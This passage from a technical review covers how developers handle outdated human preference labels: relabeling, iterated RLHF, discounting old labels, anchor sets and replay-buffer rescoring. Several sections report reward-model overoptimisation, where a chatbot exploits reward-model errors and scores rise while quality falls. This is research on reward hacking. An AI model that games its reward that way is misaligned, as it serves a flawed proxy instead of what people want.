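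Checking a random sample of the cases that the search did not return would give some protection against missed cases. If the search returned 10,000 of the 40,000 cases, moderators could read 300 of the other 30,000. If none of the 300 needed a new label, the team could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the 30,000, or 300 cases, did. The sample could still miss a small cluster of cases that need new labels, so it would also be worth searching for decisions that users successfully appealed.

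Stale labels can also spread. CaseLaw saves posts that it has moderated, and moderators periodically check a sample of them. If at least 95% of the sampled labels are right under the current policy, the whole batch can be added to the library. A batch may therefore bring in up to about one wrong label in twenty. Some of these errors will come from outdated cases, and all of them will then count as votes when CaseLaw moderates later posts.

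Relabeling may also cause problems by upsetting the balance between labels. In another test, Lu and colleagues kept the library at 40,000 cases but made the most common label eight times as frequent as the rarest. Average F1 fell from 83.8 to 69.3, because common labels win votes by having more cases. An exemption that moves thousands of cases into lower-risk categories shifts the balance too, so the team may have to add or remove cases afterwards.

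### Whether the earlier labels survive

CaseLaw overwrites labels in the library it uses for voting. This makes sense because if the old and new versions of a case both voted, they would cancel out. Lu and colleagues also keep versions of the label changes and lists of the affected cases, so someone can look up what a case's label used to be. They don't mention keeping the earlier reasons. Without those, an investigator could see that a case went from high-risk to safe, but might not know what the moderator originally objected to.

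With the right records, CaseLaw's decisions are easier to explain than those of most reward models, because an investigator can read the cases used to judge a post. For a decision from three years ago, the investigator would need the library as it stood then, including the thresholds, since cases added later may have displaced the original nearest cases. The summarising model also has to produce the same summary of a post each time. In a test with five repetitions, the company's own model led to the same five nearest cases every time. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the five nearest cases changed for about one safe post in nine.

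A team that trains reward models could use the same targeted search on its preference labels. After deciding that answers should not give a US hotline number, it could search its stored comparisons for phone numbers and for conversations about suicide, then ask annotators to judge only those again. A keyword search would miss an answer that recommends "the national helpline" without a number. OpenAI's grader could help find such answers because it already checks whether an answer provides resources, and running it on every stored answer would cost much less than using annotators. Its mistakes would affect only which comparisons annotators see, because annotators would still decide which answer is better.

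## Accumulating comparisons over successive rounds of training

A preference label can become less useful even if the rules stay the same and nobody changes their mind, because the chatbot now writes different answers. Developers deal with this by repeating the training procedure. They collect comparisons of the current chatbot's answers, train a new reward model on them, use it to train a new version of the chatbot, and then collect comparisons of that version's answers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, calls this iterated or online RLHF and describes it as effective but slow and expensive.

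Each round produces labels for new pairs of answers. Annotators don't judge the old pairs again, so there is nothing to overwrite. Developers only have to decide whether to keep training on the comparisons from earlier rounds.

### Why one round of labels is not enough

Suppose people prefer longer answers up to about 300 words, and beyond that prefer shorter ones. The first chatbot writes between 50 and 200 words, so the longer answer wins nearly every comparison, and the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Training against this reward model pushes the chatbot towards 800-word answers, which score very highly although people dislike them. This is called overoptimisation, where the reward keeps rising while the quality, as people judge it, stops improving or falls.

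The old labels are still correct, since the same people would still choose a 200-word answer over a 50-word one, but they contain no evidence about 800-word answers. New comparisons supply that evidence, though a reward model trained only on them could fail in the opposite way. If every answer in the new round has at least 600 words, the shorter one usually wins, and the reward model may give its highest score to a five-word answer. It needs data from both rounds to place the best length in between.

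*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues more generally that a network that cannot match human preferences everywhere learns the best approximation for the outputs it was trained on. Once the chatbot's outputs change, a different approximation would be best, and no number of extra labels on the old outputs will produce it.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic measured overoptimisation without collecting new labels. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a chatbot against one reward model and scored its answers with both. The scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher average scores than the other,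 which suggests that the chatbot was exploiting errors specific to one half of the labels. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the test can miss errors that both reward models share.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested what to do with the comparisons from earlier rounds. The experiments used prompts from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for simulating RLHF, and a model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. The reward models were much smaller, with 70 million parameters in most runs and 160 million in others. This difference in size represents the gap between what people prefer and what a reward model can learn about it.

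In each round, a chatbot with 410 million parameters wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the judge picked the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model on some or all of the labels collected so far. In the main comparison, they then went back to the original chatbot and trained it against the new reward model for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, the judge scored its answers to 2,000 prompts that it had not trained on. The researchers ran four rounds under each of three training rules, repeating the whole procedure with different random seeds:

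| Training rule | Labels used in round four | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 from round four | 4 |
| All rounds | 4,000 | 8 |
| Fixed-size sample | 1,000, drawn equally from the four rounds | 8 |

A chatbot tends to move further from its starting point the longer it trains, and reward models are less reliable there. The researchers therefore compared the rules at equal distances from the start, which they measured by KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence:

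KL divergence = average of ln(probability under the trained chatbot / probability under the original chatbot)

The average is over answers that the trained chatbot writes. It is measured in nats and is zero if training has changed nothing. At 100 nats, a typical answer is e¹⁰⁰ times as likely to come from the trained chatbot as from the original. This ratio is so large because it is the product of the ratios for every token (word or part of a word) in the answer. The longest answers in this study had 256 tokens. Over that length, 50 to 200 nats means that the trained chatbot makes each token about 1.2 to 2.2 times as likely as the original does, on a geometric average.

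Developers usually subtract a penalty for this distance from the reward. Wolf and colleagues multiplied the log ratio by only 0.0001, so moving the chatbot 200 nats lowered its reward by 0.02 points. This weak penalty allowed the chatbot to move a long way, which made overoptimisation easy to observe.

After a single round, the judge's scores collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, the scores no longer collapsed under any of the three rules. Training on all rounds gave the best scores, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats, and had done so since the second round. The fixed-size sample did slightly better than the latest round alone. Gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four under every rule.

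### More labels or older labels

By round four, the reward model trained on all rounds had four times as many labels as the others. Each model made five passes through its labels, so this one also received four times as many updates. Wolf and colleagues attributed its lead to the amount of data, citing earlier work where larger training sets reduced overoptimisation. Collecting 4,000 fresh comparisons in round four might have worked as well or better. But a developer has already paid for the old labels, so the practical choice is usually between 1,000 new labels alone and those 1,000 plus 3,000 old ones.

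The fixed-size sample is a better test of whether a label's age matters. Three-quarters of its labels concerned answers by earlier chatbots, yet it did no worse than 1,000 labels from the latest round. Its slight advantage is weak evidence that it was better, particularly because the latest-only rule had only four seeds. But the result does suggest that an old label was about as useful as a new one.

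The researchers also tried keeping the old reward models instead of the old labels. They combined the reward models from every round by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their parameters. At 70 million parameters, neither kind of averaging was significantly better than using the newest reward model alone. At 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to training on all the labels. Storing only the reward models is therefore risky, because a team can retrain a reward model from stored labels but can't recover the labels from a reward model.

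The most reliable approach was to keep every label but restart from the original chatbot each round. When the researchers instead continued training the previous round's chatbot, its average score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A chatbot that had learned to exploit one reward model did not recover when they trained it with a better one.

### A judge with fixed standards

The same model judged all four rounds and would have given an answer from round one the same score in round four, so the old labels never conflicted with its current standards. Pooling them gave the reward model more data on the same standards. The results support accumulating comparisons when standards stay the same, but they aren't evidence for or against keeping labels that conflict.

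If standards change, the ranking of the three rules could reverse. Suppose annotators compare answers that list a hotline with answers that don't, over four rounds of equal size. In the first three rounds, they choose the answer with the hotline 80% of the time. The company then rewrites its guideline, and in round four they choose it 20% of the time.

| Training rule in round four | Share of labels favouring the hotline | Score gap |
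|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 20% | −1.39 |
| All rounds | 65% | +0.62 |
| Fixed-size sample | 65% | +0.62 |

Training on all rounds, which did best in the simulation, would now reward the behaviour that the new guideline discourages. The old and new labels would balance after round six, and the reward model would begin to give higher scores to answers without the hotline only in round seven. Giving newer labels more weight would shorten the delay.

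The conflict would also be hard to see in the file because no two labels are about the same pair of answers. As with the shifting weights in the kidney study, the team could find the change only by comparing labels from different rounds.

Researchers could test this directly with Wolf and colleagues' set-up by replacing the judge after the second round with one that has different preferences. Four rounds took about 35 hours per run on one Nvidia A100 processor, plus about 18 hours for the judge's scoring, so the experiment would take little compute.

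### What Anthropic and Meta did with old comparisons

Bai and colleagues collected their helpfulness comparisons in three stages. The first 44,000 came from Anthropic's original chatbot. For the next 52,000, the chatbot usually wrote 16 answers and an early reward model picked which ones to show. The last 22,000 came from chatbots trained with RLHF. The team replaced these chatbots about once a week for five weeks. Each time, they mixed the new comparisons with the existing ones and trained a new reward model and a new chatbot.

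They also ran an experiment that held the number of labels constant. One reward model learned from the 44,000 original comparisons, and another from about 15,000 of each kind. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the chatbot trained with the second reward model, so the benefit of the newer comparisons didn't come only from having more data. The experiment didn't include a chatbot trained on the newest comparisons alone, so it can't show whether the 15,000 original comparisons in the mixture helped.

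Unlike the simulated judge, Anthropic's crowdworkers changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think the workers' quality probably improved. The final reward model predicted 74% of held-out choices from the first stage, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to better answers being harder to tell apart, which fits how people tend to waver when two options are close. But a change in who was judging could also have contributed. Having workers judge a few hundred of the oldest pairs again with each new batch would help separate the two explanations, because the answers in those pairs would stay the same.

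Meta took a similar approach with Llama 2, its 2023 model. It collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches and trained its helpfulness reward model on all of its own helpfulness data, plus safety data and public datasets. Meta had started with the public data while waiting for its own, and kept it after seeing no sign that it hurt the reward model. It also set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch as a test set, which lets engineers check a new reward model against the labels of any earlier week.

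When Llama 2's developers trained successive chatbots partly on the highest-scoring answers from only the previous version, the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. For later versions, they included the best answers from all earlier ones and reported a considerable improvement, without giving figures. These were model-written answers, not preference labels, but reward models might lose abilities in a similar way if engineers trained them only on recent comparisons.

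*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds of training for Llama 3. In each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data available at the time. For direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves, Meta used only the latest batches ("primarily" the latest, according to another passage), because recent comparisons look more like what the current chatbot writes.

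Each rule suits the kind of training it applies to. A reward model has to score whatever the chatbot produces next, so it benefits from having seen good and bad answers of many kinds. Direct preference optimization makes the chatbot more likely to write the chosen answer and less likely to write the rejected one, so comparing two answers it would hardly ever write does little to correct its present mistakes. Meta could follow both rules because it had kept the old comparisons and knew which batch each one came from.

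"All the preference data" excluded some comparisons. Meta used a comparison only if the annotator had called the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better", and Bai and colleagues also excluded the weakest preferences. If answers become harder to tell apart as chatbots improve, such a filter will remove more labels from later rounds, and the remaining data will lean towards earlier ones.

### Disclosures from 2025 and 2026

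The most detailed recent account also comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. At each update, the team builds a new set of example answers from recent user conversations, keeping those that a reward model scores highly. But for direct preference optimization, the team still includes preference data from Llama 3.1, the 2024 model it started from. This older data is meant to maintain performance on general benchmarks, where the standard for a good answer has presumably changed little.

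The questions Meta's annotators answer have changed in response to user feedback, new features such as image generation, and failures that needed fixing. Two questions have stayed the same: whether the character wrongly refused, and whether its answer followed a repetitive template. The team can compare answers to these two across all versions. For the other questions, a label from an early version is hard to interpret unless the team stored the question's wording with it.

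Fresh data did not prevent overoptimisation. The reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons based on user conversations, but in only 43.7% of those based on internal ones. In Meta's tests on real users, the measure of how much they chatted fell by 2.9% with version 12, after rising by 18.2% with version 11. Nie and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had overfitted to the kind of user conversations they had trained the reward model on. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

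Meta disclosed less about Llama 4. Its April 2025 announcement, quoted in a page of technical notes titled *Llama 4*, describes light fine-tuning on example answers, then online reinforcement learning, then light direct preference optimization. Meta had found that the first and last stages could constrain the model too much. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent synthesis of public material, lists the same three stages. In online reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes new answers during training and receives a score for each. If a reward model supplies the scores, old comparisons affect the chatbot only through what the reward model learned from them.

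Developers may not need to refresh the model's answers at every training step. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared fully online training with semi-online training, in which a somewhat older version of the model generates the answers, and found that the two performed similarly.

Some developers no longer collect human comparisons. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, takes its prompts from the dataset that Bai and colleagues released in 2022 but doesn't train on that dataset's preference labels. Instead, an openly available reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scores the new answers. This avoids training directly on four-year-old labels, but the scores still depend on the data used to train Skywork's model. Anyone who wanted to know why an answer received a particular score would have to trace the labels another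 developer used.

Even developers who buy new comparisons rarely keep all of them. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a supplier delivers weekly batches for about six weeks, and the buyer expects to throw out a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. The instructions are still changing in those early weeks, so the first labels may compare outdated answers and reflect outdated rules. Lambert also says that, as of 2026, no open model has come with its full human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. Outsiders therefore cannot check which rounds a reward model was trained on, or whether the standards changed between them.

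## Weighting newer judgments more: preference optimization under drift

A team with several years of comparisons can train on all of them and give older labels less weight. The weighting happens during training and doesn't change the stored labels, but it works only if every label has a date. The methods come from research on concept drift, the problem of learning from data whose underlying pattern changes over time.

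### Kinds of drift and the usual responses

Concept drift can mean that the inputs change, as when a new chatbot writes longer answers, or that people come to judge the same input differently. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) note in *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* that a change in judgment typically makes retraining necessary, while a change in inputs only sometimes does.

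Drift also varies in speed, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) distinguishes four patterns. Sudden drift happens at a precise moment, such as the day a company rewrites its guideline. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist while the new one becomes more common, as when annotation teams adopt a guideline one after another. Incremental drift passes through intermediate stages, as it would if people's preferred answer length gradually fell from 300 words to 150. In recurring drift, an earlier pattern returns, as it would if a company tightened its rules on political answers before every election.

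The simplest response is to train only on labels from a sliding window, say the last 12 months. *Active Weighted Aging Ensemble for Drifted Data Stream Classification* (2021) explains that a short window adapts quickly but may hold too few labels to be representative, while a long one responds slowly to sudden change. The team needs to know only the order of the labels. It could delete those outside the window, but then it could never widen the window again.

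Discounting shrinks each label's weight steadily with age. *Distribution-Free One-Pass Learning* (2017) describes it as roughly a continuous version of a sliding window, since very old labels end up with almost no weight. Discounting requires the old labels and their dates.

The third response is to restart after a detected change. A program called a drift detector monitors signs such as a rise in the model's errors on new labels, and engineers then retrain the model on the labels collected since the change. But according to *Learning from Data Streams* (2022), accurate detection is possible only in retrospect, and considerable uncertainty can remain even then. A team that deletes its old labels whenever the detector signals a change cannot recover them if the alarm was false or if earlier preferences return. For recurring drift of this kind, *A Probabilistic Framework for Adapting to Changing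 and Recurring Concepts* (2024) recommends recalling earlier experience.

Careless overwriting can undermine all three responses. If someone replaces a label but keeps the original date, the training code will treat a new judgment as an old one. The date also needs to be the day the person judged the pair, since a bulk import can give five years of labels the same timestamp.

### A discounted loss for preference labels

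Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply discounting to preference labels. They start from a version of the Bradley-Terry formula in which every score can change with time:

P(A over B at time t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A(t) − s_B(t))))

Nobody can estimate a separate set of scores for every week from a few labels per week. The method therefore estimates only the present scores, and uses old labels as weaker evidence about them:

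loss for one label = −γ^(T−t−1) × ln(probability the model gives to the judge's choice)

Here T is the present time step, t is the step at which the judge gave the label, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Labels from the most recent step have a weight of γ⁰, or 1. As γ approaches 1, the loss approaches the ordinary loss, which ignores dates.

Son and colleagues use this loss for direct preference optimization, though it would also work for a reward model. In direct preference optimization, the score of an answer is a constant times ln(probability under the trained chatbot / probability under the original chatbot). The discount reduces each old label's effect on these scores during training. They call the method NS-DPO, for non-stationary direct preference optimization.

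With γ at 0.95, a label's weight falls to about 0.60 after 10 steps and 0.08 after 50. The weights of all steps add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so even a very long history counts for no more than 20 steps at full weight.

The effect of γ depends on the length of a step. At γ = 0.95, a three-year-old label keeps a weight of 0.16 if steps are months, but only 0.0003 if they are weeks, which is too small to have much effect.

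In the earlier example, 70 of 100 people favoured A in the first round and 30 of 100 did three years later. Pooling both rounds gave a score gap of zero. If the old round has a quarter of the weight of the new one, A has 70 × 0.25 + 30 = 47.5 weighted labels and B has 77.5, so the gap is ln(47.5/77.5), or −0.49. That has the right sign but is still well short of −0.85, the gap in the new round alone. The result also depends on how many people the team asked again:

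| Weight of the old round | Gap if all 100 are asked again | Gap if 20 are asked again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pooling) | 0 | +0.55 |
| 0.5 | −0.27 | +0.35 |
| 0.25 | −0.49 | +0.09 |
| 0.1 | −0.68 | −0.27 |
| 0 (new round only) | −0.85 | −0.85 |

With only 20 new answers, the model keeps ranking A higher until the old labels' weight falls below 0.2. A team that collects few new judgments has to discount old ones more steeply, which also makes its estimates noisier, so discounting doesn't replace collecting new judgments.

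### How fast to forget

Son and colleagues separate two sources of error. Learning error comes from having too little evidence and grows as γ falls. Tracking error comes from using evidence about preferences people no longer hold and grows as γ rises. The best γ depends on how much preferences have changed.

They express this movement as a variation budget, B. If the preferences at each step correspond to a list of d numbers, B is an upper limit on the total distance that list travels over the whole period. The limit says nothing about timing, so preferences could use up the budget in one jump or in a hundred small moves. Their theorem then sets the discount at

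γ = 1 − √(B / (d × T))

If preferences don't change, B can be close to zero and γ close to 1. In the simulated test described below, preferences move a distance of about 3.1, with d = 8 and T about 100, so the formula gives a γ of about 0.94.

The theorem bounds the method's regret, meaning the expected reward lost by using the trained model instead of the best one for current preferences. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, regret is at most d × √B × n^(−1/4), where n is the number of labels. For methods that assume fixed preferences, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/2) when preferences are in fact fixed. Halving the guaranteed regret therefore takes four times as many labels if preferences are fixed, but 16 times as many if they drift.

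Even this slow rate assumes that the budget B stays the same as data accumulate. The theorem requires a roughly steady supply of labels, so ten times as many labels means ten times as long a history. If preferences change at a constant pace, B also grows tenfold. The limit on regret then rises with more data instead of falling, which makes sense because the added labels are all older.

The proof treats B as a known constant, which it never is for a real dataset. It also covers only models that choose answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. The formula gives no usable number for a network with billions of parameters. In most of their language-model experiments, Son and colleagues simply set γ to 0.95.

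### Tests on simulated drift

The first test used no language model. A program generated 20 labels at each of 100 steps from a list of eight preference weights. The weights stayed fixed for 33 steps, shifted smoothly to a new set over the next 33, then stayed fixed again. Ordinary direct preference optimization predicted choices at step 101 least accurately. NS-DPO was right more than 80% of the time for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97. A sliding window of 33 steps, which almost exactly covers the final stable period, reached similar accuracy after more training. Wider windows did worse because they included conflicting labels.

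The best practical argument for discounting rather than using a window is that discounting tolerates different values of γ, because a team rarely knows when its stable period began. But only this small simulation included a comparison with windows. The baselines in the Llama 2 experiments were two methods that ignore dates and one that added the time step to the prompt.

For the next test, Son and colleagues took 10,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback and assigned each to a random time step. One reward model, PairRM, chose the winners before a change point, and another, ArmoRM, chose them afterwards. Accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the trained chatbot's scores agree with ArmoRM. When the two reward models disagreed on most pairs and the change came late, ordinary training often learned PairRM's preferences because PairRM had supplied most of the labels. If the change comes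 at step 81, only 20% of the labels are new, but NS-DPO with γ at 0.95 gives them about 65% of the total weight. NS-DPO stayed above 50% accuracy in every condition, but this is a weak standard because guessing gives 50%.

Discounting older labels made little difference when the reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer. It also did no harm when there was no drift, although it removed about four-fifths of the labels' total weight. Ten thousand pairs were apparently more than this task needed, but discounting might hurt results for a team with only a few hundred labels.

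Another dataset used survey answers on global issues. The labels followed American opinion for the first third of the period and German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion for the last third, with a blend in between. NS-DPO predicted the final opinions with over 60% accuracy, against about 55% for ordinary training. Adding the time step to the prompt did not help much. The model would have had to learn that the number mattered and which way opinion was moving, and the loss did not give late steps more weight than early ones.

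For the last dataset, Son and colleagues relabeled 15,000 of the comparisons that Bai and colleagues published, using ArmoRM's helpfulness score before a change point and its safety score afterwards. Across the two experiments with a sudden change, NS-DPO's lead reached about 20 points. When the change from helpfulness to safety was gradual, its lead was over 10 points.

Part of the result on this last dataset comes from information that a real team wouldn't have. Son and colleagues chose γ with a formula that includes the change point. For a change at step 81, the formula gives about 0.76, which leaves all the earlier labels together with less than 1% of the weight. NS-DPO therefore trained almost entirely on labels from after the change. The natural comparison would be ordinary training on those labels alone, which might do just as well.

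### Relabeling as the missing baseline

None of these experiments compares discounting with relabeling the old pairs, but the UltraFeedback test has the data for a partial comparison. Its run without drift used ArmoRM's labels throughout, which is what a team would have after overwriting every PairRM label. Son and colleagues used this run to show that discounting is harmless when preferences are stable. They could also have used it to measure how much of the accuracy lost to drift discounting recovers compared with full relabeling, and so whether the cheaper method is good enough.

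The drift was also artificial. Real preferences may move less than a switch between two reward models, or move in ways that pairwise labels don't capture. Chen (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and can vote that both are bad. The votes covered pairs of models whose versions did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. But in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

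Visitors to the site write their own prompts, so comparing a fixed pair of models controls for less than comparing a fixed pair of answers, and an unchanged total could hide opposite shifts on different topics. Still, these votes give little reason to discount pairwise labels from that period. Old labels would be a bigger problem for a reward model trained on ratings out of ten, since an answer rated 7 in 2023 might be rated 6 a year later. Longitudinal data on individuals, which Keswani and colleagues collected for kidney allocation, could be used to test discounting on real changes, although those changes occurred over days.

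### Old labels on topics that rarely come up

Weighting labels by age assumes that they all become outdated at the same rate. Suppose a company changes its guideline on medical advice every year, but what people want from an explanation of tenancy law stays the same. If annotators last labeled tenancy law 60 steps ago and γ is 0.95, 200 labels that are still valid carry about as much weight as nine new ones.

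Taken alone, those 200 labels would still give the right scores. If they all have the same age, the discount multiplies the labels for A and for B equally and cancels out of the ratio. The scores go wrong because the network uses the same parameters for every topic. Thousands of recent medical labels that reward caution can push it towards cautious answers about tenancy too, and the old labels no longer have enough weight to counteract this. The experiments with NS-DPO on UltraFeedback and the helpful-harmless data could not reveal this problem, because random assignment to time steps gave every topic its share of recent labels.

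An alternative to weighting examples by age is to reduce an example's weight only when newer examples similar to it arrive. Salganicoff (1993), in *Explicit Forgetting Algorithms for Memory Based Learning*, studied this method, called locally weighted forgetting, in a program that classifies each new example by its most similar stored ones. It beat weighting by age when the mix of examples shifted along with the correct answers, and did equally well when only the answers changed. Overwriting is the narrowest version of this method, since a new label replaces the old one only for an identical pair.

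Another of Salganicoff's rules keeps every example but stops using those that have recently made wrong predictions, unless they become accurate again. Once the pattern stopped changing, this rule approached the best possible error rate, unlike the two rules that deleted examples.

Gower-Winter and Krempl apply a similar idea to decision trees, which classify examples by repeatedly splitting them into groups. At every split, their program checks whether the date separates the labels better than any other feature. If so, it compares earlier periods with the latest one and leaves out those whose labels differ significantly. It can readmit these labels the next time it trains. On preference data, the program might find that the year best predicts the winner when one answer lists a hotline, and drop the old labels for those comparisons. For recipes, it would find no such pattern and use all the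 labels. On 24 streams of data from fields such as medicine and urban development, the method performed better than most alternatives.

Jain and Shenoy at Google take a less abrupt approach in *Learning the importance of training data under concept drift* (2024). They train a helper model that assigns each example a mix of fast and slow decay rates based on its content, so its weight depends on both content and age. When they trained on five years of a collection of 39 million photographs and tested on the next five, accuracy improved by up to 15% in relative terms. They also report significant gains on other datasets. The method loses some accuracy on much older data, which would be a bad tradeoff for a reward model that must still handle questions nobody has asked recently.

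*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) reports the test closest to chatbot preferences. Its program chooses which of four recorded answers to show each participant in the PRISM dataset, predicts the person's rating, and learns from the real one. The program tracks its confidence in each feature of people and answers, and after a surprisingly bad prediction it lowers its confidence only in the features involved. The paper calculates that if 5 of 128 features have changed, lowering confidence in all 128 creates about 25 times as much uncertainty as the change requires.

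To simulate drift, they inverted all the ratings of half the users. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of the chosen answers was:

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Selective forgetting (PEARL) | 0.641 |
| Same program without selective forgetting | 0.616 |
| Always showing the answer with the highest predicted rating | 0.601 |
| Best sliding window | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |
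| No learning after the change | 0.541 |

The large gap between selective forgetting and the sliding window is a weak measure of what selective forgetting adds. The best window held 1,000 ratings for well over 1,000 users, or fewer than one each, so it could hardly learn anyone's tastes. The difference of 0.025 between the first two rows is a fairer measure. The simulation also reversed every taste of the affected users at once, so it tested whether the program could treat some people as changed and others as stable. It did not test the case that Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy use to motivate the method, in which someone starts to prefer longer answers but cares about accuracy as much as before.

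Their program forgets confidence, and the underlying network trains only on the 2,000 most recent ratings anyway. To forget selectively over years, a team needs every old label, its date, and enough information about the topic and the judge to tell which labels the new ones contradict.

Old preferences can also be kept in the model instead of in the data. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, describes training on current preferences with a penalty for moving away from the behaviour of earlier models. The penalty preserves good behaviour on rarely asked topics, but it also preserves outdated behaviour unless new labels are strong enough to overcome it. It also leaves no record of which judgments produced that behaviour.

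### Reward models that adapt from examples

A reward model might not need retraining if it could infer the standard behind a few recent judgments. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) trains such a model on many kinds of judges. When preferences change, operators show the model new examples without changing its parameters.

They found that choices alone were not enough for their model. For a judge unlike any in the training data, its predictions kept some error even with unlimited examples, which they proved for a simplified one-layer network. The limitation comes more from that network than from the labels, since under the Bradley-Terry formula the share of people choosing A reveals the score gap if enough of them answer. But a reward model usually gets only one answer per pair, which shows which option was preferred but not by how much.

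Sun and colleagues recover the strength from how long people take to decide. In a standard psychological model, evidence for one option accumulates until it crosses a threshold, so strong preferences lead to quick choices. If a choice of B counts as +1 and a choice of A as −1, then

score gap in favour of B = ½ × (average choice / average response time)

In the model's units, a gap of 1 produces an average choice of 0.46 and an average decision time of 0.23, while a gap of 2 produces 0.76 and 0.19. With the larger gap, people choose B more often and decide faster. Dividing average choice by average time gives 2 for the first gap and 4 for the second, so the ratio doubles when the gap doubles.

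In simulations with unfamiliar judges, adding response times raised the accuracy of a GPT-2 model from 69.4% to 87.5%. With familiar judges, accuracy fell slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%. The researchers also used real choices from 42 people, who picked between two gambles and received one of the two foods in their chosen gamble at random. With 16 examples from people it had not trained on, the model was right 70.5% of the time with response times and 63.1% without. With four examples, the figures were 60.5% and 58.1%.

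Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times are hard to measure reliably outside a laboratory. An annotator may answer quickly because the choice is easy or because they have stopped reading, and some of the least stable participants in the kidney study answered relatively fast. Reading two long chatbot answers also takes much longer than looking at pictures of food, so most of the recorded time would reflect the length of the answers. A team that wants to try the method later has to record response times now, because they can't be recovered from the labels.

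The problem of dates remains with this approach because someone still has to choose which examples to show the model. Showing the latest 16 means using a sliding window of 16 labels. The scores also change with the examples, so explaining an old score requires a record of the examples used to produce it.

### Asking a fixed set of questions again

Every method so far works better if the team knows whether preferences have changed, and on what. The team can find out by having annotators judge a fixed set of pairs again at intervals. If annotators label only new answers, the team can't tell whether a difference in the labels comes from changed preferences or changed answers.

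*Who Drifted* (2026) uses this design to monitor language models that act as judges. Before monitoring begins, the researchers set aside items, called anchors, whose human labels never change. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores a random anchor. A new version of the chatbot changes the incoming answers but not the anchors, so if the anchor scores move, the judge must have changed.

Human judges are less steady than software and may remember the anchors, so some of their judgments will inevitably change. The direction of the changes helps to separate drift from random variation. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in research papers, had two annotators each judge 80 hidden repeats. The first kept 61 of their original labels and the second kept 67. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying"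 to something else, which looks like noise. The second changed two to "annoying" and none from "annoying" to something else. The second annotator had also called more items annoying in the second batch than in the first (10.0% against 5.6% of the items from 2026), but two changes are far too few to confirm a drift.

A larger set gives a clearer answer. Suppose annotators judge 200 anchor pairs twice and each time make their usual choice with probability 0.8. About 64 answers will change even if preferences are stable, roughly 32 in each direction. The difference between the two directions has a standard deviation of about 8, so a split of 40 to 24, a net shift of 8 percentage points, would be reasonable evidence of drift. The directions have to be based on the content of the answers, such as towards or away from the one that lists a hotline, because counting switches from the left answer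 to the right one would not show drift.

Repeated rounds would also help in choosing γ. They would give a rough measure of how fast preferences have been changing, to use instead of the budget that Son and colleagues assume. Anchors on several topics could show where a discount is unnecessary. If annotators still give the same answers about tenancy law, the old labels on it can keep their full weight, even if answers about medical advice have changed.

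If the team overwrites the anchor labels, it loses its point of comparison. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends giving the set a version number and storing a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. In its sample log, a language model's agreement with the human consensus on such a set starts at a kappa of 0.61, falls to 0.58 after a model update two months later, and falls to 0.53 a month after that, when a change in numerical precision triggers a warning.

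## Overwriting computed rewards: relabeling a replay buffer

Discounting and anchor sets only work if old labels stay in the file. In one branch of reinforcement learning, engineers keep the human judgments but routinely overwrite the rewards that a program calculated from them, and their systems learn better as a result.

The best-known example is PEBBLE, a method for training simulated robots that Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel published in 2021. The earlier system by Christiano and colleagues learned only from fresh experience, which took a lot of interaction with the environment and many human comparisons, according to *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024). PEBBLE needs less of both because it reuses old experience, but the rewards stored with that experience go out of date.

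### How PEBBLE stores and rescores experience

A replay buffer stores the past experience of an agent (the program that is learning to act). Each entry, called a transition, records the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the agent trains on batches drawn repeatedly from this buffer, not just on its latest experience. Researchers call this off-policy learning because much of the stored behaviour comes from earlier versions of the agent.

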